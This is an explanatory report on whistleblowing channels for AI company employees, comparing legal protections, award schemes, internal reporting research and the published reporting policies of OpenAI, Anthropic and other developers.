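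The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents in any EU language. Officials can ask further questions through a secure inbox without learning who the whistleblower is. This is useful for technical evidence, since an evaluator may have forgotten to say which version of the model she tested or how many attempts it needed. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use the tool.

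People without a professional connection to the provider have to use a separate channel, the European Commission's AI Act Complaints Tool. It requires their name and contact details, so an employee who used it by mistake would give up her anonymity.

A researcher in San Francisco seems able to use the whistleblower tool, because eligibility depends on her connection to a company that provides such models. But § 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, not of the AI Act, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators as recipients. She could therefore have no clear protection except her anonymity when she sends evidence to the office best able to act on it.

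Until August 2026, the Commission warned European users of its whistleblower tool, too, that they had no legal protection from retaliation if they breached a non-disclosure agreement. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the notice.

### The SEC and Congress

The SEC is the natural recipient for report A, about executives deceiving investors. In February 2025, it created a unit for fraud involving emerging technologies, including AI. But by March 2026, the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership, according to Debevoise.

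The SEC could also act on report B if the company had told investors that it ran the missing test. SEC staff would compare that statement with the company's records, which is work they already do, and wouldn't need to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon. But because the SEC polices the statement rather than the testing, the company could comply in future by telling investors that it no longer runs the test.

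Congress can investigate, question executives in public and change the law, although it can't fine a company or withdraw a model. It is a sensible recipient for report C, where the difficulty is that no law forbids the release. But a Californian researcher would be taking a risk, because the Institute for Law & AI warns that "federal authority", the phrase in SB 53, may not include members of Congress.

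### Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties

Some governments pay a whistleblower part of the money they collect because of her information. The SEC pays between 10 and 30 percent when the penalties exceed $1 million. If it collected $50 million from an AI company that had lied to investors, the employee who exposed the lie could receive between $5 million and $15 million.

The programme is still running, but it paid $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, far less than in earlier years. Debevoise attributes the decline partly to closer scrutiny of claims. The Department of Justice started a pilot programme in 2024 that pays people a share of the assets forfeited in some criminal cases.

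Neither programme is aimed at AI safety, but the New York City Council is considering a bill that is. Its speaker, Julie Menin, has proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies after reported violations, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The Council held a hearing on 5 October.

California's AB 2021, introduced in February 2026 by Assembly Member Pilar Schiavo with the backing of the state's privacy agency, would have paid whistleblowers for reporting violations of the state's consumer privacy law. An engineer could have earned an award for revealing that her company broke that law to obtain training data, but not for reporting a skipped biological test. Under the bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2021* (2026), the award would have been 15 to 33 percent of the fines, after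 a small deduction for a grant fund. To qualify, a whistleblower would have needed a lawyer and had to declare under penalty of perjury that her information was true to the best of her knowledge, which would probably have discouraged frivolous claims.

AB 2021's last recorded step was a referral to two committees on 2 March, and LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* listed no further action in June. The legislature finished its session on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Legislation* (2026), so the bill has almost certainly lapsed.

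### Do awards help or harm internal reporting?

The case for awards is that retaliation law, at best, mostly restores what an employee has lost, and someone risking a career and several years of equity may want more than that. The SEC pays only when information leads to successful enforcement, so its payments are evidence that people with useful information do come forward, but they don't show how many would have done so without an award.

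An award depends on the size of the penalty as well as the percentage. At AB 2021's rates, the maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million would produce an award of at most $330,000, well below a year's pay for a typical Anthropic engineer, according to figures Ganz and Koch cite. Unless legislators also raised the penalties, an award scheme for AI safety would give the best-paid staff little reason to risk reporting.

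The main objection to awards is that they draw reports away from internal channels. The Department of Justice rewards only information it doesn't already have, so Debevoise expects employees to go to the department before telling their companies, which might otherwise report themselves first. National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026) similarly warns that AB 2021 would have given employees an incentive to report a company that was already working to fix the problem, arguably even if fixing it was their own job.

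Neither source gives figures on how often employees bypass their companies for this reason, but the incentive exists, and it does more harm in safety cases than in fraud cases. Suppose an evaluator learns that her team is about to skip a promised test. If she tells her manager and he restores the test, there is no violation or penalty, so she gets no award. If she waits until the company releases the model and then reports to the government, she might receive one. A law should not reward waiting, even if few safety researchers would do it for money.

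Careful drafting can reduce the problem. Under the Justice Department's programme, a company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint, and meets the other conditions, can qualify for a presumption that prosecutors won't charge it. That gives managers a reason to investigate quickly. AB 2021 would have let the privacy agency consider, when setting an award, how promptly the whistleblower had complained internally. An AI scheme should include a similar rule, preferably a stronger one.

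No version helps much with report C. A lawful release produces no penalty, and so there is nothing to share.

### Independent advice and secure storage

Before she chooses a recipient, an employee may want to know whether the company has broken a law, whether other experts would share her fear, and how to preserve her evidence. AIWI and similar organisations support employees in this position.

Psst, another of these organisations, runs an encrypted platform where AI workers in any country can document and submit a concern. According to Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*, Psst can route a report to regulators, academic researchers or public-interest groups, depending on its subject and seriousness. Workers in countries with weak whistleblower laws stand to gain most, because they may have no official body they can safely report to.

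Anonymous reports are hard to corroborate and easy for a company to dismiss. Psst is building relationships with trusted intermediaries who can judge a report's credibility without exposing its source. It also encourages workers to submit emails, test results and meeting notes, though non-disclosure agreements usually cover these documents.

An employee's legal position depends on whom she consults. The federal immunity for trade secrets can cover showing a file to a lawyer, but not giving it to an outside scientist or uploading it to a non-profit's archive. Encryption makes the company less likely to find out, but it does not make the disclosure lawful. It is therefore safer to see a lawyer before uploading anything.

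She can still get a technical second opinion if she leaves out the secrets. In report C, the researcher could ask an independent expert what safeguards a developer should have before releasing a model that can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid. She couldn't show the expert her test logs or describe the unreleased model in enough detail to identify it. The answer would be less reliable because the expert couldn't check whether she had run the test properly. It might still help her judge whether her alarm was reasonable, which is the standard most of these laws apply.

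### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon took his concerns to the public. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text, images and code, first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. Mint, drawing partly on the Wall Street Journal, reports that he had believed Anthropic was more transparent about safety. He grew more worried after incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic, and considered moving to a safety role. He decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race", and resigned in September.

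Mint doesn't describe what Coxon told his bosses or how they replied, so the case is little evidence of how well Anthropic handles internal reports. Coxon wanted the industry to slow down, and a manager could have listened carefully and still been unable to make that happen.

In his resignation post he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He later described a start-up culture of breaking things and fixing them afterwards. These are judgements, and the press accounts mention no internal document or unpublished test result to support them. He may have had none, or he may have been keeping to his confidentiality obligations. In either case, outsiders had no new evidence to check his accusations against, and the companies had little basis for claiming that he had leaked anything.

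American whistleblower law would have done little for him once he went public. He had already quit, so he could not be fired. Before quitting, he met Daniel Kokotajlo, who had faced a similar choice at OpenAI two years earlier and told him that quitting was right.

The post made a little-known engineer famous, and Menin asked him to testify at the Council's hearing on 5 October. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply with a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

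Coxon told the Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Menin asked the companies to give a number for the worst case. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer declined, but said companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans can keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to the Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

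Going public suited Coxon's message because he wanted the development of the most capable models to slow down, and no attorney general could have ordered that based on his report. Only legislators could, and a city council has limited power over companies that operate worldwide. The researcher in report C, by contrast, knows about one dangerous model and needs someone to act before its release, and publishing the details might help an attacker.

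## Why are internal reporting systems needed even where the law is strong?

The people who can act before a release usually work for the company planning it. A senior manager can postpone a launch the same afternoon, while an attorney general would first have to find a law that the launch breaks. The argument for internal channels also depends on most employees who report a problem telling someone at the company first. If both points are right, a company with a bad channel wastes most of the warnings it gets, however well the law protects the people who gave them.

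### Where do people report first?

Supporters of internal channels often cite a figure from the SEC's *Whistleblower Program* (2021), an annual report to Congress by the agency's award programme staff. About 60% of award recipients in fiscal year 2021 were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of these insiders had raised their concerns with a supervisor, with compliance staff or through an internal reporting system before going to the SEC, or understood that their supervisor or compliance staff already knew.

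The 75% figure covers only insiders. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, misstates it as three-quarters of all recipients, but 40% of recipients were outsiders, such as defrauded investors and market experts. The insiders in question make up a little over 45% of all 108 recipients. The 75% is still the more relevant number, because outsiders have no employer to report to.

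The data covers only people who later reported outside their company and won. It omits an engineer who told her manager about a problem and saw him fix it, because she had no reason to write to the SEC. It also omits a colleague who complained internally without result and gave up. These omissions make internal reporting look rarer than it is.

Other features of the figure make internal reporting look more common. It includes insiders who told nobody because they thought their bosses already knew. The SEC can also pay a larger award to someone who reported internally, which gives people a reason to do so and to mention it when they apply. And award recipients are a tiny group. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year, some 12,000 of them from just two people, and gave awards to 48 individuals. (Awards usually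 come years after the tip, so this isn't a success rate.)

The SEC (2019) reported a figure similar to the one for 2021, with seven of the eight people who received awards in the 2019 fiscal year having told the company. But the *Digital Realty* ruling in 2018 gave employees a reason to go to the SEC first. Tips rose that year, and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* quotes the agency's view that the ruling may have been partly responsible.

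The pattern looks similar among whistleblowers who go to journalists. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* draws on its writer's experience as a reporter who worked on the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency, and with many other whistleblowers. In his experience, they usually raised a concern informally, often more than once, and almost all then tried an official channel and failed before they approached the media or legislators. This is one person's experience, and people whose companies listened to them would not have called him.

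The SEC's award recipients and journalists' sources do not represent employees in general. Learning how employees in general respond would require a survey of people who had noticed a problem, including those who did nothing. Still, most reports by AI safety staff probably begin inside the company, because an evaluator's job is to tell her managers what her tests found. Her first report of a dangerous model is often just the test report, and she may not think of it as whistleblowing until someone ignores it.

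This suggests that the first internal report usually goes to a manager, not a hotline. The SEC's figure counts reports to either. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that a large share did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. So besides setting up a web portal, a company that wants to hear about problems has to make sure that a manager who hears a serious concern in a meeting passes it on to someone who can investigate.

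### What can a company do that a regulator can't?

A company can act before any harm occurs. In report B, the company is about to skip a biological test it promised. If an employee reports this internally on Monday, the head of safety can order the test on Tuesday. The Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53 only once the company has failed to comply. Transformer points out that a model could also become dangerous well before release, while only the company's own staff are using it and outsiders may not know it exists.

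Company staff are also better able than regulators to judge uncertain technical evidence. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack on a power grid in three runs out of twenty. That might be a serious warning, or the simulation might have been too easy. A colleague with access to the model can run the test another two hundred times, make the simulation more realistic and look for similar attacks in the training data. A regulator who receives the twenty results would need access to the model before doing any of this. The European Commission can demand access, but this takes time.

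Secrecy is also less of an obstacle inside the company. An engineer doesn't breach her non-disclosure agreement by showing her full test logs to a colleague who already has permission to see them. If she sends the same logs to a government agency, her immunity for disclosing trade secrets depends on whether she is reporting a suspected violation of law.

Finally, a company can respond to a concern even when no law has been broken, for example by postponing a release. In report C, which concerns a lawful but dangerous model, most of the American officials who might receive the researcher's evidence have no clear power to act on it, but her company could strengthen the model's safeguards before releasing it.

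A company can do all of this, but a particular reporting channel may not be able to. A compliance officer who can investigate harassment but can't read a test log is little help in the power grid case, and someone who understands the log may have no authority to delay a launch. AIWI asks whether a company's investigators are equipped to evaluate technical reports, which is more useful than asking whether a hotline exists.

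### When is a company's policy an enforceable promise?

A company can promise more protection than the law requires. Its policy could cover good-faith reports of any serious danger, even one that breaks no law, and reports of any breach of the company's own safety framework. It could also protect contractors and former employees, whom many of the American statutes leave out or cover unclearly. In California, an engineer outside the safety team has no clear statutory protection for report C, but her employer could give her some protection by changing its policy.

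But her protection depends on the policy's wording. A company might say only that it values open discussion and does not tolerate retaliation, which is mainly a statement of intent. She would have something to sue over if the company instead promised not to dismiss workers, demote them or reduce their equity for reporting a serious danger in good faith, and said that they could enforce this promise in court.

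American courts sometimes treat a specific promise in a staff handbook as part of the employment contract, though the rules vary by state. Companies often guard against this by writing that the handbook is not a contract, that employment remains at will, and that they may change the policy at any time. An employee who relies on a policy should look for these sentences before the promises. AIWI asks companies to state clearly that their policy creates individually enforceable rights and who holds them, which would remove most of the doubt about whether the promises are binding.

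Even an enforceable promise usually protects an employee less than a good statute does. No government agency investigates a breach of contract for her. A court would probably award her lost pay, but usually not the punitive damages that New York's § 740 allows. The company may also be able to send the dispute to private arbitration, which Sarbanes-Oxley forbids for claims under that Act. Arbitration can also restrict what an employee says publicly. Transformer describes how Meta enforced an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company.

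A well-drafted policy could deal with some of these problems. The company could give up arbitration for retaliation claims, agree to pay an employee's legal costs if she wins, and promise that later changes won't affect reports people have already made. Without that last promise, a company could encourage a researcher to report a concern and withdraw her protection after she does.

### Do companies with busier channels have fewer problems?

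The largest study of internal channels covers ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyses nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. It examines how many reports each company received, how detailed they were and how often managers reviewed them. It then compares the number of reports with later government fines and lawsuits, controlling for other differences between the companies.

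Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller fines and material lawsuits. This is more consistent with reports helping managers hear about problems early enough to fix them than with reports being a sign that a company has more problems.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. Companies that used their internal reporting systems one standard deviation more (a sizeable but not extreme difference) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

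These are correlations, and they could exist even if the reports prevented nothing. Companies that used their systems more were older and more profitable, while those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Welch added, in remarks on the website of the law firm Constantine Cannon, that companies with more internal reports also do more to solicit them. Good management could lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch controlled for some of these differences, but they could not control for everything that makes a company well run.

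The outcomes Stubben and Welch measured are also costs to the company, not harm to the public. A company might pay less in settlements because managers learned of a defect early and repaired it or, less attractively, because its lawyers learned of it early and had longer to prepare. Stubben and Welch favour the first explanation, which is probably right for most cases, but we can't distinguish the two from lawsuits and fines alone.

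These reports are also very different from reports about AI safety. Almost 55% concerned human resources, including discrimination and harassment. Another 15.7% concerned business integrity, such as bribery and falsified records, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7% were about accounting, although Congress had originally required the systems for accounting complaints. AI safety concerns can be harder to verify, because a company can usually tell whether a manager falsified his expenses but may never find out whether a model would have helped someone build a weapon.

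AIWI cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, a firm that sells reporting software. Among the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said they had uncovered over 80% of the damage through their whistleblowing channels. But companies could only report the damage they knew about.

An experiment can avoid the problem of well-run companies because the experimenter decides who has a channel. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of what happens when punishment for misconduct is mild and hesitant, which it says is usual in practice. It concludes that such a system may do more harm than good, and warns that a channel can give a false impression of compliance at a company where misconduct is common. A laboratory is an artificial setting, but the warning is plausible because employees soon learn whether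 anything happens after a report.

### How often do companies retaliate?

Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of retaliation from the records of internal channels. Stubben and Welch could not identify the people who reported, so they could not find out how many later lost their jobs. EU governments do not have to collect this information.

Enforcement figures are even less helpful. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) counts five enforcement actions for retaliation since the programme began in 2011, and 32 for impeding people who wanted to report. Over the same period, the SEC gave awards to 444 people. The small number of retaliation cases relative to awards doesn't show that retaliation is rare, because the SEC chooses which cases to bring, employees can sue for themselves, and many disputes end in a private settlement.

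Some retaliation would also be hard to count. One AI insider told AIWI in an anonymous survey that using official channels would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A researcher who stops receiving invitations to important meetings may not know whether her report was the reason. A survey of dismissals alone would miss her case. Counting every slight that followed a report would include it, along with some slights that had nothing to do with the report.

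Even an accurate retaliation rate could mislead someone who is deciding whether to speak up. If only people who trust their managers report, few of them will face retaliation and the rate will be low. The risk could be higher for a colleague who has kept quiet because she doesn't trust her own manager.

### The case against reporting internally

Critics of internal channels worry mainly that a report exposes the employee, gives the company time to protect itself, and can take the place of a report to someone outside.

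An employee can be easy to identify even if she doesn't give her name. If only four people saw the results of a biological test, the company knows that an anonymous report about those results probably came from one of them. She may also attract attention before she reports anything. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when a member of their team took training on the internal whistleblowing process. The SEC, by contrast, has a legal duty not to reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, with some exceptions.

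The company also learns from an internal report what the employee knows. Managers who want to hide a problem can then restrict her access to files, start criticising her work and prepare an explanation for the regulator. The risk is greatest if the company's lawyers run the channel, as Transformer reports they do at OpenAI. They would have to defend the company if she later took her complaint outside the company, so they have a conflict of interest even if they are honest.

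The worst outcome for the public may be an internal reporting channel that works just well enough to keep problems private. An employee who waits three months for an answer may miss the chance to warn a regulator before a model is released. If the company quietly fixes the fault, other developers with the same fault won't hear about it. And legislators may see a hotline and conclude that they don't need inspectors. IZA World of Labor, which publishes summaries of economic research, says one advantage of internal reporting is that it reduces reports to the authorities and so helps companies avoid fines. But that benefits the public only if reports fall because there is less wrongdoing, rather than because the authorities don't hear about it.

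Heavier use of internal reporting systems does not seem to keep employees from going to regulators. An earlier version of a study by Stubben and Welch found no association between the use of these systems and the number of reports to regulators. Stubben and Welch also found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal reports after 2010, when Dodd-Frank introduced awards for reporting to the SEC. Some employees may have switched to the SEC, but the share could also have fallen because other complaints became more common. Complaints about human resources, for example, peaked in 2017, around the time of the #MeToo movement. The study did not look at reports about AI.

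### Replies to the critics

The first two objections have partial answers. A company can let employees report to someone independent, such as a board member or an outside firm, who removes identifying details before passing the report on. This won't help much if only four people know the facts, but it helps with broader concerns, such as a habit of cutting tests short. An internal report warns the company, but it also makes it harder for executives to claim later that they didn't know. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see a reporting system as a liability because it leaves a digital record that a court could order them to hand over. The employee should keep her own note of when she reported and to whom, without copying confidential files.

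Critics are right that an internal channel is a poor substitute for outside scrutiny, but companies and employees don't have to choose between them. In one case from the 2024 fiscal year, a whistleblower kept raising a problem internally until the employer investigated and reported itself to the SEC. The SEC then opened its own investigation and awarded the whistleblower more than $37 million. The employer might have behaved differently if the whistleblower had lacked the right to go to the SEC.

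Not everyone who persists gets this result. Another whistleblower repeatedly reported concerns internally before going to the SEC and other officials, and received $114 million, the largest award up to that time. The award came after the investigations, and after the whistleblower had "suffered serious personal and professional hardships", according to the SEC.

Stronger law may also improve internal channels. Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that companies often improve their internal reporting when a country passes whistleblower protections, so that senior managers hear about problems earlier. This seems plausible, because ignoring an employee is riskier for a company when she can safely take her complaint elsewhere.

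### Which route suits which report?

The best route depends on who made the decision, how much time is left and whether anyone outside can act.

In report A, executives are deceiving investors. If the chief financial officer is inventing the figures, an employee who raises the matter with him would alert him that she knows, and he might destroy the evidence. That evidence consists mostly of financial records, which the SEC knows how to read. The critics are right in this case, and the employee should probably see a lawyer and go to the SEC first. If the culprit is a junior accountant whose superiors would be appalled, she can reasonably tell them on the same day.

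Report B favours the internal route if the release is still some way off and the person who skipped the test does not control the channel. The company only needs to run the test. The employee can ask for an answer by a date that leaves time to go to the Attorney General before the launch. If the company ignores her and releases the model, she has a violation to report and a record that she warned the company.

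Report C is the hardest case. Outside the EU, few authorities could stop the release, so the employee who made this report depends on her company more than the employees behind the other two reports do. But the company has already seen her results and decided to go ahead, and it may lose a great deal of money if it reverses that decision. Sending the same evidence back to the executives who approved the release is unlikely to achieve much. An internal channel helps her only if it reaches someone who did not approve the release and can delay it, such as an independent committee of the board.

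## What reporting systems do AI companies have, and how good are they?

Most AI companies keep their rules for handling reports private, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning like report C, about a lawful but dangerous release, would reach anyone able to delay the release. OpenAI and Anthropic have published at least some of their rules, but both sets have gaps that would matter to the researcher who made report C.

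Other industries have already worked out what an internal reporting channel needs. The international standard ISO 37002 and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce describe how to run one, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive makes some of the same features compulsory.

### One report from intake to outcome

Suppose an evaluator learns on 1 May that her company will release a model on 1 June without the biological test it promised, as in report B. She knows which director cancelled the test and decides to use the company's reporting portal.

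The portal first has to accept reports from her and on her subject. If she works for an outside testing firm, she may find that only employees can use it. If it covers only breaches of law and company policy, she can use it for report B but not report C. An evaluator who has to choose between "fraud", "harassment" and "theft" may pick one at random, and her report may then go to someone in human resources who has never heard of the test.

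An employee who reports a concern should be able to withhold their name and still answer an investigator's questions. Even if the software hides their name, a director may recognise their phrasing if the investigator forwards the report word for word. The investigator should paraphrase the report and get the employee's consent before sharing anything that could identify them.

If a portal sends each report to the head of the department concerned, a report about a cancelled test would go to the director who cancelled it. He would learn that someone had objected and could write a justification for skipping the test before anyone asked for one. Someone therefore has to check for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigator. The company's lawyers have a conflict, and so does an executive whose bonus depends on the launch. For technical reports, the people who best understand the test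 may all have worked on the model. The company can instead hire an outside expert under a confidentiality agreement, preferably before it needs one.

Neither the EU's three-month deadline nor SB 53's monthly updates would guarantee her an answer before the release. The investigator should therefore start by asking her when the harm could happen, and aim to answer before then.

If he agrees with her but the director still refuses to run the test, he needs to reach someone who can overrule the director, ideally board members who do not work for the company. He should not need an executive's permission to contact them. Even a report that reaches the board can be useless, for example if it appears only as one of fourteen "policy complaints" in a quarterly table.

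A director may guess which employee reported him. He is unlikely to fire her immediately, but he could leave her out of the next project and give her a poor annual review. If the company only asks her about retaliation a month after her report, it would miss a poor review given later. Someone outside her department could instead check her pay, assignments and reviews for a year.

The investigator may also wrongly reject her report. If she can appeal to a different person, the company has another chance to catch the mistake before a regulator does. Without an appeal, she can only drop the matter or report it outside the company.

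The company should also publish how many reports it received, how many it upheld and what it changed as a result. Employees who learn that a report led the company to restore a test have a reason to file their own. They would learn much less from the number of reports alone.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI says it introduced its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published that October, let employees raise concerns with their manager, human resources or the legal team, or through the hotline. The current version, dated 12 January 2026, adds a separate process for "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026).

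OpenAI defines these broadly, as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The employee does not have to allege a breach. One of OpenAI's examples is insufficient mitigations for known risks, which describes report C almost exactly. The policy also applies to contractors and interns.

OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The employee who made the report gets an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. For certain complaints, such as retaliation, the company may follow up with the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

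When an employee raises a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team consults subject-matter experts and tries to determine whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. It may then take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review has ended but sets no deadline for finishing it.

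This process could fail the researcher in report C. The right decision makers have already seen her evaluation and approved the release. The compliance team could find that the right people were properly involved and close the case without anyone deciding whether the safeguards work. The board committee might delay the release, but it would receive her warning only if the compliance team forwarded it.

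Report B could fall under either process. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee with evidence that managers deliberately skipped the test should report it as misconduct, because she would then be more likely to get an investigator and a deadline. Few employees would think of this, and an intake officer could easily choose for them.

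OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle treatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company has to be able to criticise poor work, but a manager who wanted to punish a whistleblower would probably describe the punishment as feedback or performance management.

OpenAI's policy lets employees go to any outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. It also counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they deny.

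AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with whistleblowing scholars and lawyers and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) concludes that the new version at least partly addresses eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. One improvement is that the compliance team now runs the hotline and coordinates reports, which partly answers the criticism that the company's lawyers ran the channel.

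AIWI still could not tell how independent the compliance team is from the lawyers and executives. It found no right of appeal, no separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders, and no wording that makes the protection from retaliation enforceable in court. OpenAI also does not expressly commit to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may do some of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report has little to go on besides the written policy.

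### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. Report B fits the published policy well, but Report C does not, because the company in that case has kept every promise in its framework. SB 53 requires Anthropic to accept some reports like Report C from its safety staff, but the published policy doesn't explain how to make them.

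Anthropic employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, the provider whose records Stubben and Welch analysed. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote. Reports about the officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president instead.

The second rule prevents a report from going to the person it accuses. But the officer may have a stake in the outcome even when nobody accuses him. His title suggests that he is responsible for making the framework work, so a serious breach would reflect badly on him. The president is a better recipient in such a case but is still an executive of the company that wants to release the model. An employee also may not know who approved the decision, and so may not know whether her report concerns the officer.

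Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members, but outside research partners and evaluation organisations also seem able to use the channel. That would give them a reporting route that many American statutes do not. AIWI was still trying to clarify whether they can use it.

Anthropic also promised to measure compliance with the policy through continuous monitoring and through internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, no other frontier AI company had publicly made such a commitment. Anthropic did not specify what it would measure, and the commitment to monitor does not require it to publish the results.

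Members of the public have separate ways to report problems. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an email address for reporting "jailbreaks" (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and programmes that reward people for finding security flaws. These are useful for reporting a fault in a model, but not for reporting that managers ignored one.

### What the other companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine AI companies, using evidence up to 3 June. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven companies had no public whistleblowing policy, though several had published fragments of one, such as a code of conduct that forbids retaliation.

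Meta has a whistleblower policy but shows it only to the people it covers. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a further procedure for AI risks. Employees would be able to use it, anonymously if they wished, to report breaches of Meta's safety framework and catastrophic risks. Reports would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta has not explained publicly how it would handle a report about either executive.

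| Company | Has it published a policy? | Does the published material cover safety concerns about lawful conduct? | Who handles reports? | Does it publish outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, but without a formal investigation | The compliance team, with experts on the subject | No |
| Anthropic | In part | Only if the conduct breaches its safety framework | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | No, but it promises to monitor the system |
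| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels | No published policy | No published policy | No |
| Meta | No, but its code of conduct and hotline are public | A procedure under development would cover catastrophic dangers | Under that procedure, a governance team and two executives | No |
| xAI | No | It says staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government | No published policy | No |
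| Mistral | No, but it says that it has one | No published policy | No published policy | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No, but Alibaba's code of ethics is public | Only if the conduct breaches the code or a company policy | The compliance officer | None found |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No | No published policy | No published policy | None found |

Several of these companies probably have better systems than the table shows. Google, for example, gave the Institute more details in a survey. A blank still matters to someone considering a job offer, because she may not be able to read the policy until she joins.

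### The "Publish Your Policies" campaign

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called "Publish Your Policies" to press companies to fill these gaps. It started with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. The campaign asks for two levels of transparency.

A company reaches AIWI's Level 1 when it publishes its whistleblowing policy, including who and what it covers, how investigations work, how long they take and how an employee can appeal. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice. AIWI suggests publishing the number and outcomes of reports, complaints of retaliation, the share of reports that are anonymous, and survey results on whether employees know about and trust the system. The levels measure openness rather than quality, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing evidence that its system works badly.

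The campaign covered six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. In August 2025, AIWI listed only OpenAI at Level 1 and none at Level 2. The other five were at Level 0, which means they had disclosed that they had a policy, but that alone is of little use to an employee.

One company reacted by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Koch would not name the company to Transformer because he was still trying to work with it privately. He said AIWI had offered its help before and after the launch.

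Since then, Anthropic has published its partial policy and OpenAI has rewritten its own. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the two updates could push other companies to follow. By June 2026, none of the remaining four had done so, and no company had reached Level 2.

It is hard to know how much of the progress is due to the campaign. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when AIWI's recommendations arrived. The new version took effect in the same month as SB 53 and refers to the law. Anthropic may have acted more voluntarily. AIWI credits it with being the first company to publish its policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, though SB 53 was already law by then.

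### How the AI Safety Index grades whistleblowing

The first of two relevant measures in the Index is a score out of 10 for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute rated the policies on 29 criteria, drawn from ISO 37002, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and the EU Directive, plus some specific to AI. It used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave zero on any criterion for which it had no information.

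The second measure is a letter grade for "governance and accountability". Independent experts base it on the company's legal structure and three whistleblowing indicators: the policy's transparency, its quality, and how the company has treated people who speak up. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averages their grades.

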